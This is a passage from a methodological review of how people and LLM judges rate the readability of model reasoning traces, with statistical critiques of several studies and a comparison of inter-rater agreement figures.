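- **Templates**, which Bhambri and colleagues call verifiably correct traces, came from a program. They name the relation between two periods of time, such as "during", and then quote the relevant fact or facts from the list.

The later version of the study, which Bhambri and colleagues published in 2026, gives these scores for each question, here with some of the wording shortened or changed:

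| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps or conclusions | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
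| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The trace agrees with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How hard did you have to work? | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| How frustrated, annoyed or stressed did you feel? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

On the six statements, where higher is better, R1 traces averaged about 3.39, explanations 4.28, summaries 4.48 and templates 4.77. On the three workload questions, where lower is better, R1 traces averaged 4.59, templates 2.53, explanations 2.50 and summaries 2.43. Although templates were rated best on the statements, participants who read them reported more effort than those who read summaries or explanations, perhaps because template readers have to compare the dates themselves.

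Bhambri and colleagues tested the differences with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often each group has the higher score. A tie counts as half for each group. The smaller count is called U. Two groups of 25 make 625 pairs, so U should be close to 312.5 if the groups don't differ.

Readers scored R1 traces significantly lower than templates, summaries and explanations on all four interpretability measures (predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness). In the comparison with templates, U was between 161 and 178.5, with p-values of 0.00022 or less. The U of 176.5 for predictability means that when each R1 reader was paired with each template reader, the R1 reader gave the higher score in only 28% of pairs.

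The workload results were less uniform. R1 readers reported significantly more effort and frustration than every other group. They also reported significantly higher mental demand than template readers, but the differences from summary readers (p = 0.055) and explanation readers (p = 0.21) were not significant. Bhambri and colleagues did not test summaries, explanations and templates against one another, so the ranking of those three is based on the scores alone.

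### Other reasons for the difference

The simplest alternative explanation for the low ratings of R1 traces is length. In one example, about the French politician Gilbert Collard, the R1 trace has about 320 words, the explanation 200, the summary 80 and the template 40. The four types rank in the same order from shortest to longest as they do from best to worst on the average of the six statements. Participants may have disliked R1's way of reasoning, or just the amount they had to read. To separate the two, a researcher would need ratings of short R1 traces or of templates with extra text.

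The types also differed in their arguments. One question was about the offices that Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, a nineteenth-century Canadian politician, held while in the House of Commons. The R1 trace and the template both listed two, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation included only the first, on the ground that nobody can sit in both chambers at once. Readers of explanations therefore rated a different argument as well as a different style.

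Each participant saw only one type, so nobody compared a template with an R1 trace. Bhambri and colleagues chose this design to avoid bias, and it does prevent one kind, because a person who had just read a 40-word template might rate a 320-word trace more harshly than it deserved. But it also leaves the groups without a common standard. People who saw only templates had no reason to expect anything fuller, and might have rated the templates lower after reading a trace that checked each date. Bhambri and colleagues report that the groups were similar in age and education, which makes it less likely that differences between the participants explain the difference in ratings.

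The results also depend on only five questions, all about overlapping dates. The Mann-Whitney tests account for variation among readers but not among R1 traces, so they support the conclusion that other people would find these particular traces harder than the alternatives. Traces about algebra or computer code could get quite different ratings, and Bhambri and colleagues limit their findings to the type of question they used.

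Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM judge, gave R1's traces 99.20% for legibility, whereas these participants gave them 3.46 out of 5 for being easy to follow without confusion, about 62% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. The two sets of traces came from different tasks, and the judge and the participants answered different questions. A trace that is "totally understandable" in the end can still confuse a reader for a moment. Even so, a near-perfect score from the judge is not enough to predict that people will be comfortable reading a model's traces.

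### Problems with the reported figures

Several of the study's numbers are inconsistent. Both versions describe the scores in the table as medians, but a score of 3.46 is more likely to be an average. The median of 125 whole-number ratings (25 people each rating five traces) would be a whole number. If Bhambri and colleagues had first averaged each person's five ratings, the median of those 25 averages would be a multiple of 0.2.

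That explanation doesn't work for the workload scores. According to the 2025 version, participants answered those questions once, at the end. An average of 25 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.04, such as 4.64 or 4.68, but ten of the twelve workload scores, including 4.65, are not. The test results are also hard to reconcile with the scores. Mental demand was 4.65 for R1 traces and 2.92 for explanations, a very large gap on a five-point scale, yet the difference was reported as not significant. If those scores were averages for groups of 25, U could be no higher than about 200, but the reported value is 264. For frustration, the comparison of R1 traces with templates has a U of 176.5 in the text and 102.5 in the table.

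The 2025 version is also inconsistent about the number of participants. Its abstract and method description give 100 people in four groups, while its introduction gives 125 in five. The 2026 version gives 100 throughout. A fifth group may have rated the deliberately wrong templates, which the 2026 version prints next to the other examples, but neither version reports any ratings for them. If people had rated a wrong template almost as highly as a correct one, that would have suggested they were responding to its short, tidy form.

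These problems make the decimals unreliable but probably don't overturn the main result, since R1 traces scored about a point below the average of the other trace types on every statement.

Neither version reports how far the participants agreed. Bhambri and colleagues could have calculated this within each group, because all 25 people in a group rated the same five traces. But the result might have been hard to interpret, because five traces of the same type, on the same kind of question, probably differ little in readability, which lowers measures such as the intraclass correlation. If each participant had rated all four types, the traces would have varied far more, and an agreement figure would have been more informative.

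### Several qualities in one score

On the readability scale from 0 to 5, a trace can lose marks for its language, structure, logic or redundant steps. The scale doesn't clearly place a trace that is well written and logical but makes the same point twice. It can't get a 5, because level 5 allows no redundancy. The description of level 4 includes only minor language problems, which the trace doesn't have, and the description of level 3 includes redundant steps along with unclear phrasing. One careful rater could choose 4 and another 3 even if they agree about everything in the trace.

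Chen and colleagues used the scale to compare two sets of outputs from the same model, one produced from a video alone and the other from the video plus written notes on the events. Two raters with professional backgrounds in computer vision and causal inference each scored 100 randomly chosen traces from each set. Their average readability score was 3.2 with the video alone and 3.5 with the notes, while accuracy rose from 41.9% to 46.7%.

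Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the notes made the reasoning more coherent and logically grounded. The ratings alone can't establish that, since smoother wording or less repetition could have raised the average by the same amount. Chen and colleagues also don't report how far the two raters agreed or how much the scores varied. If the scores for each type had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. A difference of 0.3 would then be roughly twice its standard error, which is fairly weak evidence even before allowing for any bias the two raters shared.

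The legibility scale has a similar problem because it covers both language and intelligibility. The German derivation of the hypotenuse and a string of random letters both get 0. Emmons and colleagues are strict because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. But a developer who sees a model's average score fall needs to look at the traces to find out whether they have become confused or have only switched language.

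Asking about each quality separately, as Bhambri and colleagues did, should avoid this, but only if readers judge the qualities separately, and some of the scores suggest they didn't. The six scores for explanations all lie between 4.26 and 4.29. Templates got 4.72 for having no major gaps, although they never compare the dates that decide the answer, while R1 traces that went through the listed positions one by one got 3.33. Participants who liked a trace may have agreed with every favorable statement about it. Xiao and colleagues looked for this kind of blurring between qualities, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) calls a halo effect. Participants may also have thought that leaving out a comparison of two dates was too trivial to count as a gap. The group scores can't show which of these happened, though each participant's individual answers might.

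LLM judges show a similar pattern. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a model rated traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Its scores for faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency), coherence and the usefulness of each step correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so scoring all three added little to scoring one. Scores for the fourth quality, whether the trace stuck to the facts of the problem, correlated less strongly with the others, at 0.35 to 0.61.

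High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because a trace with a muddled argument may well be worse in other respects too. A better test is to damage one quality and see which scores change. When Emmons and colleagues removed paragraphs or important steps from traces, the judge's coverage scores fell significantly, while its legibility scores for the remaining text often stayed high. Researchers could test human readers the same way by deleting a step from an R1 trace. If readers judge each quality separately, their ratings for missing steps should fall much further than their ratings for consistency with the facts.

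## Studies that compare two traces side by side

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two traces for the same problem and chooses the one that is easier to follow. The rater doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 on a rating scale, and a strict rater can make the same choice as a generous one. Comparisons can also separate traces that would both get the top score.

The main drawback of side-by-side comparison is reading time, since raters must read two traces for each judgment. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from six with four traces to 190 with twenty.

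### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each trace a strength s, and the probability that a rater chooses trace A over trace B is

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose 30 raters judge each pair among three traces:

| Pair | Choices |
|---|---|
| A and B | 20 for A, 10 for B |
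| B and C | 20 for B, 10 for C |
| A and C | 24 for A, 6 for C |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these choices exactly. Under the model, the probability that A beats B is 4/6, that B beats C is 2/3, and that A beats C is 4/5. Real choices rarely fit exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

The model also predicts choices for pairs that nobody has judged. If no one had compared A and C, the other two rows would still give them strengths of 4 and 1, and so a prediction that 80% of raters would choose A. Researchers can therefore skip many pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the traces.

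The model only works if a single scale can describe the raters' preferences. Suppose they chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by 20 to 10. Every trace would have 30 wins, so the model would give all three the same strength, even though raters had a two-to-one preference in every pair. That could happen if they judged by length when one trace was much longer and by missing steps when the lengths were similar. Comparing the model's predictions with the actual choices would reveal the problem.

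### Structured and plain traces

When a study compares only two kinds of trace, researchers can report how often people chose each, without using a statistical model. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReFIne* for a training method that makes models write in labeled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts, sets out a plan, works through the problem with references to those sections, gives the answer, and rates its confidence in that answer. For comparison, they trained plain models of the same sizes, which write one continuous stretch of reasoning and then an answer.

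The *ReFIne* project page shows a structured trace for a school problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. The trace lists five facts and a four-step plan before the main working, then calculates 16 − 7 four times, including once in the final answer. Readers might rate this trace differently depending on how much they want a plan or dislike repetition.

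The human study compared the two eight-billion-parameter models on 20 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (a wider range of mathematics), AIME 2024, and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice questions). Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair. They could call either trace clearly or slightly easier to read, or call the two equal. The instructions told them to ignore whether the mathematics was correct and gave five criteria:

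- **Orientation and plan:** the trace conveys a concrete approach to the problem.
- **Local cohesion:** sentences follow logically, with explicit transitions.
- **Focus and economy:** the trace has little repetition and doesn't wander.
- **Reference clarity:** terms and variables are introduced before use and keep their meaning.
- **Organization:** the reasoning progresses clearly, regardless of headings or tags.

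Under the last criterion, raters are supposed to ignore the headings, but under the first they give credit for a plan, which only the structured model had learned to write as a separate section.

The percentages that Sun and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of judgments:

| Benchmark | Structured clearly easier | Structured slightly easier | Equal | Plain slightly easier | Plain clearly easier | Total |
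|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15 | 17 | 1 | 18 | 9 | 60 |
| MATH-500 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 27 | 6 | 59 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 48 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 5 | 60 |
| Overall | 60 | 59 | 2 | 83 | 23 | 227 |

Overall, people preferred the structured traces by 52.4% to 46.7%. The lead was largest on AIME, at 62.5% to 37.5%. On MATH-500, people preferred the plain traces by 56.0% to 42.3%.

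Sun and colleagues report 240 judgments, three for each of 80 problems. But their percentages fit a total of 227, with 119 for the structured traces, 106 for the plain ones, and two ties. Twelve of the 13 missing judgments are from AIME, and Sun and colleagues don't explain the shortfall.

### Whether the gap exceeds chance

Of the 225 judgments that favored one trace, 119 favored the structured trace. That is less than one standard deviation (√225 / 2, or 7.5) above the 112.5 expected if people had no preference. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 42% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the structured traces' share runs from 46% to 59%.

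Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats all the judgments as independent. Three workers who judge the same pair are reacting to the same text, so they tell researchers less than three workers who judge different pairs. The usual correction divides the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgments per pair and ρ is the correlation between judgments of the same pair. If ρ is 0.3, the 225 judgments are worth about 141 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 45% and 61%. If the three workers always agreed, the judgments would be worth only 75, and the interval would run from 42% to 64%.

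No single benchmark shows a clear preference either. Even if the judgments are independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as AIME's about 11% of the time and one as uneven as MATH-500's about 36% of the time. The MATH-500 result is therefore weak evidence that structure makes those traces harder to read.

The evidence for the structured traces is stronger if clear preferences count for more than slight ones. Workers called the structured trace clearly easier 60 times and the plain trace clearly easier 23 times, but they called the plain trace slightly easier 83 times and the structured trace slightly easier 59 times. With two points for "clearly" and one for "slightly", the structured traces lead by an average of 0.22 points per judgment. That is 2.3 times its standard error if the judgments are independent, and 1.8 times if their correlation ρ is 0.3. Workers may really prefer the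 structured traces, but the result depends on the choice of points and on a correlation that nobody has reported.

Sun and colleagues don't report how far the three workers agreed, which makes the nearly even split hard to interpret. The workers may have been close to guessing on every pair, or they may have agreed that the structured trace was easier for about half the problems and the plain trace for the other half. Three workers choosing at random would all pick the same trace 25% of the time, so a much higher rate of unanimous choices would have shown that they were responding to something in the traces.

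### People and LLM judges

Most of the readability results in *ReFIne* come from LLM judges given the same instructions as the workers. Sun and colleagues first used QwQ-32B, which is from the same Qwen family as the models they tested. They then repeated the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus, in case QwQ favored its own family.

| Judge | Size of the models compared | Structured easier | Equal | Plain easier |
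|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 billion | 52.4% | 0.9% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus | 8 billion | 26.3% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus | 4 billion | 32.7% | 43.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus | 1.7 billion | 32.1% | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B, on three harder mathematics contests | 8 billion | 68.3% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

The overall averages for people, QwQ and Claude Opus all favor the structured traces. Sun and colleagues conclude that the three agree on the direction of the preference, and that this validates using automatic judges for large evaluations. The human result adds little support for that conclusion, because the structured traces would have come out ahead about half the time even if people had no preference.

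Claude Opus's preference for the eight-billion-parameter model's structured traces is also small, at 4.6 points. Sun and colleagues don't say how many pairs it judged. A difference of that size would need about 870 independent pairs to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The full benchmarks contain more problems than that, so the preference may well be real.

The judges differ more in the size of the preference. QwQ chose the structured trace in 68.3% of its comparisons, and people chose it in 52.9% of theirs, excluding two ties. The abstract of *ReFIne* reports a 44.0% improvement in interpretability, based on automatic measures across three model sizes. The human study doesn't show that people find the structured traces much easier to read, as a developer who read only that figure would expect.

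Even if a judge's average matched people's, that would not show that it can replace them. If people and a judge each chose the structured trace in 53% of pairs but for unrelated reasons, they would agree on only about half the pairs. Validating the judge requires comparing its choice with the workers' choices on each pair, but Sun and colleagues report only the totals.

### Ties and forced choices

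People called the traces equal in 0.9% of judgments, while Claude Opus did so in 39.5% to 52.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that people tend to commit to a preference when they see two options. People may also have answered "slightly easier" where Claude Opus answered "equal", since "slightly" made up 63% of the human answers. Some paid workers may have worried that "equal" would look like refusing to do the task.

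The treatment of ties can change a result considerably. The table shows the share for the structured traces of the eight-billion-parameter model under three rules:

| Rule | People | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out ties | 52.9% | 54.8% |
| Count a tie as half a win for each trace | 52.9% | 52.3% |
| Count only "clearly easier" | 72.3% | 54.9% |

Under the first two rules, people and Claude Opus look much alike. Under the third, people seem to have a strong preference, but this is based on only 83 of the 227 judgments. Researchers should choose a rule before seeing the results, because afterwards they can easily pick the one that suits them.

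Some researchers remove the "equal" option and make raters choose one trace. This can reveal small preferences that raters would otherwise not report, because pure guesses should split evenly over many judgments. But a 50–50 split could then mean either that raters see no difference or that they disagree strongly.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) requires an LLM judge to choose one trace from each pair. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if its preference changes, the paper counts the pair as a tie. A tie may mean that the traces are similar, or that the judge favors whichever trace is in a certain position.

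### Order and wording

The order of the traces may also influence human raters. Someone who has just read one trace already knows the problem and probably the answer, so the next trace may seem easier. Fatigue could instead make it seem harder. Sun and colleagues don't report which trace the workers saw first. If the structured trace was always in the same position, a bias of three percentage points toward that position would be enough to explain its entire lead.

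Researchers can't easily show a person the same pair in both orders, because the person will remember it. They can instead show each order to half the raters, which is easier with an even number of raters per pair than with three. Randomizing the order for each judgment, as *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) does for an LLM judge, also prevents a consistent advantage for either kind of trace. But the instructions in that study include a space for the name of the method behind each trace, and real names there could bias the judge whatever the order.

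The question put to the judge may cover more than readability. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) define comprehensibility as how well a human reader can follow a trace without much mental effort. But their LLM judge chooses the trace with stronger logic, clearer wording and fewer reasoning flaws, so a trace could win because it is more correct, even if it is no easier to read. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing only traces that reach the right answer, though their reasoning may still differ in quality.

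*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* asks raters which of two traces reads more naturally, as if someone were genuinely working through the problem, and then which has less repetition and flows more smoothly. The answers could differ, because a trace full of second thoughts might seem more natural but also more repetitive and less smooth.

### Rankings of four traces

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare to rank four traces from most to least understandable, which gives six pairwise choices. Each researcher saw five examples from a set of ten medical calculation problems. They also rated the traces from 1 to 5 for clarity of steps, ease of following, and their own confidence that they had understood.

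Two kinds of trace came from single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The other two came from ensembles, in which two models proposed each sentence and a third model's probabilities decided which one to keep. The reported differences imply these average positions, where 1 is the most understandable:

| Source of the trace | Average position |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of QwQ-32B and DAPO | 1.7 |
| DAPO alone | 2.3 |
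| Ensemble of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS alone | 3.2 |

In the main analysis, participants' rankings of the top two kinds of trace differed significantly (p = 0.005), but their ratings did not on any of the three scales. Comparisons are supposed to have this advantage over ratings. But a test in the appendix found significant differences on all three scales too. That test used 375 pairs of ratings, five times the 75 that 15 people and five examples should produce, so it may greatly overstate the certainty of the results. Pal and colleagues don't report how far the participants' rankings agreed.

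Pal and colleagues also found that the traces people ranked higher were more likely to lead different models to the same answer. With only four kinds of trace, this could easily be a coincidence, and they advise caution.

### No absolute level

A trace can be preferred in every comparison even if raters find it hard to read. In the Bradley-Terry example, strengths of 400, 200 and 100 would fit the choices just as well as 4, 2 and 1, because only the ratios matter. Three nearly unintelligible traces could therefore produce the same strengths as three clear ones. This matters for the AIME result in *ReFIne*, where the structured traces had their largest lead. AIME problems are hard, and Sun and colleagues don't report the workers' mathematical background. Some workers may have been unable to follow either trace and chosen the one with a visible plan.

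Researchers can measure how good each trace is, as well as which is better, by asking for scores along with choices. The judge in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* gives both traces a readability score from 1 to 10 and then names the better one or declares a tie, so the results distinguish a pair scored 9 and 8 from a pair scored 3 and 2. *ReTrace* (2025), which tested ways of displaying traces as diagrams, also asked people for both choices and scores. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the diagrams to the raw text. On a scale from 1 to 10 for usefulness, the median was 8 for the diagrams and 4 for the raw text. The choices alone would not have shown that participants found the raw text of limited use.

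## How closely raters agree in practice

Researchers who measure agreement on reasoning text report figures from slightly worse than chance to above 0.9. The highest come from people who sorted the steps of a trace into defined categories, and most of the lowest come from people who gave an impression of a whole text. Few researchers report agreement on the readability of traces, and Bhambri et al., Chen et al., Sun et al., and Pal et al. do not report any figures for it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as labeling traces or rating short explanations.

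### Labels for steps and whole traces

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turn a trace into a diagram of steps connected by arrows. Each step gets one of eight labels for its role, such as planning, reasoning, restatement or reflection. Each arrow gets one of 14 labels for the relation between two steps, such as a later step carrying out an earlier plan or contradicting an earlier result.

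Four of the paper's authors labeled 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Two of them labeled each trace independently, starting from the same division into steps, which one author had made. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the roles and 0.919 for the arrows. For the arrows, the annotators decided whether each of 122,630 pairs of steps was connected, and if so how. Most pairs have no arrow, but alpha corrects for that, so easy agreement on those pairs can't explain the high figure.

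The most common disagreement about roles was between reasoning and another label. For example, one trace included a remark that the midpoint formula could give some coordinates because a point was a midpoint. One annotator called this reasoning and the other called it planning.

Raters have agreed much less when labeling whole traces. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) studied problems on which formal logic and everyday judgment differ. In standard logic, for instance, a duty to recycle a bottle implies a duty to recycle it or burn it at home, an inference most people would reject. Two annotators read 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a related non-reasoning model, and labeled the style of each trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model's traces and 0.15 for the other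 model's.

For example, one trace about the bottle relied mainly on what the duty means in practice but also mentioned the logical rule. One annotator labeled it "everyday" and the other "mixed". They may have noticed the same things and differed only on whether one mention of the rule is enough to make a trace mixed.

Ozeki and colleagues checked this with three yes/no flags that the annotators had also filled in, for explicit signs of logic, everyday interpretation and uncertainty. They used a fixed rule to rebuild the labels from these flags. Traces with only logical signs were labelled formal, those with only everyday signs were labelled everyday, those with both were labelled a conflict, and all others were labelled undetermined. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. They conclude that the reasoning model's traces contain more explicit signs of its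 style. With 34 traces per model, however, each kappa could easily be off by 0.25, so the evidence for a difference between the models is tentative.

The two experts in *Learning How to Cube* (2026) did a similar task, picking out the main heuristic in each of 50 traces, and reached a kappa of 0.37. Agreement was much higher in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), where three annotators evaluated ten chains of legal reasoning under 11 written guidelines. Their average kappa was 0.82, though ten chains is a very small sample. In *MiraMind* (2025), two evaluators judged 100 traces about mental health on four criteria and agreed on 83% to 92% of the traces. They had more borderline cases when judging whether each step was adequate, because one evaluator could consider a step necessary while the other thought the model could have shortened it.

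### Impressions of clarity and quality

An early study of readability found almost no agreement. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) had two language models explain in three sentences why a social media post was or wasn't hateful. The models wrote for readers at one of four levels, from sixth grade to college. Five annotators with degrees and a background in computational linguistics or machine learning read 200 of the explanations. They correctly identified the intended level 23.7% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

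Hsu and colleagues merged the scores for readability, coherence and informativeness into two classes each before calculating agreement. They report an alpha of 0.037 and a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters) of 0.139. Both are low, and they probably come from different versions of the ratings, because the two measures give nearly identical results when every rater has rated every item in two classes. Hsu and colleagues point out that they had asked for opinions, and that people often disagree about hate speech. The explanations may also have been too alike, since the differences between levels, as measured by readability formulas, were smaller than the instructions called for.

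In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) found low agreement in one group of raters and high agreement in another. The raters scored the clarity and informativeness of human-written explanations from 1 to 7, for example explanations of why one sentence follows from another. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reached an alpha of only 0.139, although each had at least 5,000 approved tasks. Huang and colleagues replaced them with trained graduate students, who reached 0.721.

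Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a more recent figure for clarity in *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*. Five people rated models' answers to questions about medical images, and agreed with an alpha of 0.22 on clarity and 0.37 on completeness. Five medical reviewers also scored 100 worked examples of reasoning that the team used for training. Their alpha was 0.33 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.53) for the quality of the biomedical reasoning and 0.55 for whether the example relied on the right images.

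Other studies of explanations and model answers fall across a wide range:

- Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ten laypeople rate chatbots' answers to medical questions on ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how easy they were to act on. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.50 for the average of all ten. Five physicians, who rated other qualities such as accuracy, had an ICC of 0.49 for their average.
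- In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), the highest ICC for a single rater's judgment of explanatory text was 0.138 among five pathologists and 0.226 among three clinicians.
- In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the ICC for one person's rating of how coherently a model had interpreted a remark was 0.492.
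- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared experts' rubric scores for the traces of AI agents that plan experiments. For the quality of the agents' predictions, the experts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.651.

Raters can also disagree when they compare texts side by side. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists compared 50 pairs of explanations. All four preferred the same method for the quality of the concepts used, each choosing it in 30 to 38 pairs, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 because they differed on which pairs were exceptions. Kappa was −0.06 for faithfulness, where one specialist called 45 pairs a tie and another never used that option. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found an alpha of 0.25 among people choosing between chatbot replies.

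### The figures side by side

| What people judged | Raters | Statistic | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between steps | Four authors, two per trace | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.92 | Lee and colleagues |
| Role of each step | Four authors, two per trace | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.89 | Lee and colleagues |
| Legal reasoning, under 11 guidelines | Three annotators | Cohen's kappa, average of pairs | 0.82 | *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* |
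| Four criteria for mental health reasoning | Two evaluators | Percent agreement | 83–92% | *MiraMind* |
| Main heuristic in a trace | Two experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | *Learning How to Cube* |
| Style of a reasoning model's trace | Two annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.29 (0.48 from flags) | Ozeki and colleagues |
| Style of a non-reasoning model's trace | Two annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.15 (0.19 from flags) | Ozeki and colleagues |
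| Clarity and informativeness of explanations | Trained graduate students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 | Huang and colleagues |
| Clarity and informativeness of explanations | Crowdworkers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.14 | Huang and colleagues |
| Quality of an agent's predictive reasoning | Experts | Rank correlation | 0.65 | *Beyond Accuracy* |
| Ease of understanding and two other qualities | Ten laypeople | ICC, average of ten | 0.50 | Afolabi and colleagues |
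| Coherence of interpretations | Three raters | ICC, one rater | 0.49 | *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* |
| Quality of biomedical reasoning | Five medical reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | Chen, Fu and colleagues |
| Clarity of medical answers | Five raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | Chen, Fu and colleagues |
| Explanatory text for pathology reports | Five pathologists | ICC, one rater | 0.14 at best | *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* |
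| Readability, coherence and informativeness of rationales | Five annotators | Krippendorff's alpha; Fleiss' kappa | 0.04; 0.14 | Hsu and colleagues |
| Better concepts in one of two explanations | Four specialists | Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 | *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* |

The statistics in the table can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The laypeople's 0.50 describes the average of ten people's ratings, while the 0.49 for coherence describes a single person's. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one layperson's rating would have a reliability of only about 0.09. If one expert always scored a point lower than the other, the rank correlation of 0.65 would stay the same, but alpha would fall.

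Percent agreement can't be compared directly with kappa, as an extreme case from Saad and colleagues shows. Two annotators graded 200 traces pass or fail on four criteria. On one criterion, both passed every trace, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. An LLM judge passed 199 of the same 200 on that criterion, so it agreed with each annotator 99.5% of the time, but its kappa with each was 0.

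In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a university policy chatbot's answers. Their agreement on whether the answers stuck to the source documents was 0.894 by alpha, which gave credit for near misses, and 0.848 by Fleiss' kappa, which did not. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts rated the clarity of short case descriptions, with agreement coefficients between 0.94 and 0.97. The study used an AC-type coefficient, which tends to be high when most scores fall in the same category, so the gap between these figures and the 0.22 for medical answers is weak evidence of which raters agreed more.

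Researchers also differ in which texts they use to calculate agreement. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some earlier studies in its field used only texts on which the annotators had already shown some consensus. This leaves out the hardest cases and raises the measured agreement.

### Why some judgments agree more than others

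Raters tend to agree more on defined labels than on impressions, but there are exceptions. Kappas were below 0.4 for two defined labels, style and main heuristic, while alpha was above 0.7 for the trained students' clarity ratings, which are impressions. The studies also differ in several other ways that could explain the generally higher agreement on defined labels.

Differences in agreement may partly reflect who did the rating. The annotators of *ReasoningFlow* had helped write the scheme, so they probably shared an understanding of it that its written definitions don't fully convey. Lee and colleagues take their alphas as evidence that annotators can interpret the categories consistently, but people from outside the team would be a better test. Huang and colleagues' two groups differed by 0.58, which is as large as most of the gaps between labels and impressions in the table. General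 expertise accounts for the differences less well, because the four specialists who barely agreed on explanations each had at least ten years of experience.

Length alone does not explain the pattern. The rationales with an alpha of 0.04 had three sentences, while the traces in *ReasoningFlow* had about 53 labeled steps each. But *ReasoningFlow*'s annotators judged one step at a time, whereas Ozeki and colleagues' annotators had to sum up a whole trace in one word. The amount of text behind each judgment may matter more than the length of the document. Short texts can produce high agreement on clarity. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), some pairs of experts had kappas above 0.8 for the clarity of language in brief descriptions of what software users need. None of these studies measured agreement on the clarity of traces thousands of words long.

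When annotators are given ready-made steps, they can't disagree about where to divide the text. Lee and colleagues count "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" as two steps, a result and a plan. An annotator who left the sentence whole would have to choose one label for both. The reported alphas don't include this kind of disagreement, so they are probably higher than they would be if annotators started from the raw text.

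Raters can disagree even when the text is already divided into units for them. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked the points in an AI agent's list of actions where someone should step in. Alpha was 0.047, and the kappas for the three pairs of raters ranged from −0.18 to 0.35. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) asked people about individual reasoning steps and found that agreement varied widely, even on whether the arithmetic was correct.

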